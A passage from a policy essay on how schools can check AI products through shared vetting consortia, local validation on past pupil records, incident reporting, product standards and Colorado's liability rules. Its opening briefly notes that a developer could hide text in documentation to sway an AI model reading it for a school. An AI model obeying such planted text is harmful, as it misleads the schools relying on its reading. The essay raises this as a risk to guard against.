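An AI model that reads the documentation for a school can point out an empty field, which the school can then ask the developer about. It cannot detect a false but plausible accuracy figure from the document alone. A dishonest developer might also hide text in the file to influence the model's answer.

### Vetting on behalf of many schools

Schools can also share the work of reading. If 50 schools each spent 4.4 hours reading one tool's document and working out what it meant for them, that would take 220 hours. If they formed a consortium and gave one expert 20 hours for the same job, it would take 24 minutes per school. The expert could also learn to compare figures from different companies, which a head teacher rarely has the chance to do.

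American school districts already share some privacy work through the Student Data Privacy Consortium, which often lets a district adopt the terms that another district has agreed with a supplier. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, publishes risk ratings of AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies, offers a standard fact sheet for suppliers to complete, so that buyers can all ask the same questions.

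Suppliers often refused to complete the fact sheets they received from the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, and a fact sheet alone doesn't give a buyer the power to make them. A consortium could respond by refusing to buy for any of its members. This might be the main advantage of joining one for a small school, which would otherwise have to accept the standard contract.

The consortium's mistakes would also reach every member. Pooling helped so much in the earlier calculation because 50 schools read the document independently, whereas one central expert has only one chance to notice the problem. The expert may also know nothing about a particular school's mid-year arrivals. A consortium could reduce both problems by asking a few very different schools to read the document too. If suppliers pay for their own ratings, the rating body has the same conflict of interest as New York's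 hiring auditors.

### Testing the tool on local pupils

Local validation, or testing a tool on the deployer's own data or people, can find a fault that the developer never described. A school could run the drop-out tool on records from three years ago and compare the pupils it flags with those who later dropped out, without waiting for new results or acting on untested flags. The school would need to give the tool only the information available at the time and make sure that the developer had not trained it on the same records.

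The University of Michigan's test of the sepsis model shows how useful this can be, but a small school has too few pupils to repeat it alone. If 20 schools with 30 leavers each pooled their records, they would have 600 leavers. If the tool really finds 65 per cent of them, the schools would probably measure between 61 and 69 per cent, well below the developer's 80 per cent. If 240 of those leavers had joined mid-year and the tool found 40 per cent of them, the schools would probably measure between 34 and 46 per cent for that group, which is precise enough to expose the weakness.

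Someone would have to combine the records, protect the pupils' privacy and run the analysis. A law could require the developer to pay for this work and let a consortium or regulator supervise it. Otherwise schools would have to pay, and those with analysts would do most of the testing.

An applicant-ranking tool is harder to check in this way because the school can see how well the pupils it accepted did, but not how the rejected applicants would have done there. It could still test whether changing only the name or previous country of schooling on an application changes its rank.

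### Passing reports from one school to the others

When a school discovers a fault, others that use the same product should hear about it. European schools will have to report certain risks to the developer and the regulator. Colorado does not require schools to report faults, but its rules on updates could have a similar effect. If a school tells the developer about a weakness and this changes the product's known limitations, the developer has to notify every deployer.

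Incident reporting works best for faults that people can see. Suppose 300 schools use a product and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a particular fault within a year. The chance that at least one school reports it is 99.8 per cent. If each school's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of any report falls to 26 per cent. Schools may readily notice and report a false gun alert, but they are unlikely to report that the drop-out tool missed a student who later left, because staff have no particular reason to blame the software.

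Reporting costs less than testing, and it can correct a false document if a school's experience contradicts it. But somebody has to look for patterns in the reports, and the developer may prefer to treat each one as a local mistake. Sending the reports to a regulator or consortium as well would make it harder for the developer to do this. Those who receive the resulting warnings also have to act on them, and doctors who received letters about drug risks did so only some of the time.

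### Product standards and approval before sale

England has started to set expectations for the products themselves. The Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety standards* cover areas including filtering, monitoring, privacy, testing, manipulation and pupils' mental health. They are mainly for developers and suppliers, but schools can also use them to choose products. The department acknowledges that companies further up the supply chain have to meet some of the standards, which matters for a small company that builds on an AI laboratory's model.

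For now, a school may have only a supplier's word that it meets the department's standards. After the department updated them in January, Teachmate (2026), a supplier that says 2,300 schools use its platform, published a table showing how it meets each one. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. Their experience was probably useful, but the table is still the supplier's own disclosure, which a school has to take on trust.

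The department is considering consulting on a certification scheme, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* says the department is also working with researchers to explain the standards through examples. A certificate could spare schools much of the reading if the certifier tested the product itself. But the standards concern generative AI, so a drop-out tool that only calculates a risk score might not need a certificate.

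The EU requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but Article 43 of the AI Act lets developers of educational systems carry it out themselves. Independent approval would be closer to the FDA's review of new medicines. Schwartz and Woloshin explain that FDA reviewers spend up to a year on the evidence, which usually includes at least two large randomised trials.

A trial of the drop-out tool would need about 13,500 pupils, or 23 schools of 600, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the drop-out rate from 5 to 4 per cent. In practice it would need more, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar outcomes. The developer would presumably pass the cost on to schools, and a major update could require another trial.

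A regulator's approval doesn't remove the need for judgement. The FDA approved a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept although its own medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against it. An AI tool could pass a large trial and still work badly for an unusual group of pupils.

### Liability and the statement of intended use

Developers would have more reason to find and repair faults if they had to pay for the harm those faults cause. Under Colorado's 2026 law, a developer's liability depends partly on its documentation. In the text passed by the Colorado General Assembly, courts divide responsibility for unlawful discrimination between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. But the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".

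Suppose the ranking tool unfairly marks down applicants who attended primary school abroad, and several of them win $100,000 in a discrimination case. If the developer sold the tool for all applicants, the court might find the developer 70 per cent at fault, so it would pay $70,000 and the school would pay $30,000. But if the document limits the same tool to applicants educated in the United States, the school overlooks this, and the court accepts the limit, then the developer pays nothing and the school may owe the full $100,000 for the same harm.

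The school might have a good reply, because the Act joins "documented", "marketed" and "advertised" with "or". A developer that advertised the tool for all applicants may therefore be liable even if its document contains a narrower statement. No court has interpreted this provision yet. Schools would be wise to keep the sales brochure and any emails from the salesperson.

As Dupree (2026) explains in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the Act cancels contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, so a contract can't simply undo the division of fault. But the rule has an exception for uses that the developer did not intend or promote, as long as the developer supplied the required documentation. A complete document can therefore protect the developer even if nobody at the school reads it. This gives the developer a reason to write one and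 to define the intended use as narrowly as it can.

The fault rules apply only to discrimination. If the drop-out tool misses mid-year arrivals, a family would have to show that this discriminated against a protected group, or rely on some other law. The Act doesn't give schools or families a new right to sue over a missing or misleading document. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030, if he thinks the company can correct the problem, he usually has to give it 60 days to do so first.

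Lawmakers could give warnings less weight in deciding liability. Bambauer describes two approaches in American product liability law. The older one lets a seller assume that buyers will read and follow a warning. Under the newer one, a warning may not be enough if the manufacturer could have removed the danger at a reasonable cost. If a legislature applied the newer approach to school software, a developer could not escape responsibility by disclosing the problem with mid-year arrivals when it could easily have switched off the predictions for them. But pupils can sue only if they discover the fault and can show that it harmed them. A small developer might also close before it paid, as AllHere's collapse suggests.

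### Costs, and what happens when the developer is wrong

The last column of the table covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

| Proposal | What it mainly improves | Who would usually pay | If the developer's information is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or layered document | Understanding | Developer | Staff understand the wrong figure more easily |
| Restriction built into the product | Understanding and action | Developer | The software applies the wrong limit |
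| AI reading | Opening and understanding | School or district | The AI may repeat the error |
| Shared vetting | Understanding and bargaining power | Member schools or government | One error can mislead every member |
| Local validation | Discovery of undescribed faults | Schools, unless the law makes developers pay | The test can expose it |
| Incident reports | Discovery and warning | Developer and regulator | Visible failures can expose it |
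| Independent approval | Testing before use | Developer, then schools through higher prices | A reviewer with the test data may find it |
| Liability | Incentives to test and repair | Whoever the court finds at fault | The document becomes evidence against the developer |

A developer can often pay for a test more efficiently than its customers can. If a careful evaluation of the drop-out tool costs $60,000 and 300 schools use it, the developer could cover that by charging each school $200. A start-up with ten customers would have to charge each of them $6,000, which supports Perault's concern about small companies. Governments could pay for a shared set of test records so that new companies would not have to collect their own. Whoever runs the set would have to keep some records secret, because a developer that had seen them all could adjust its tool to pass the test.
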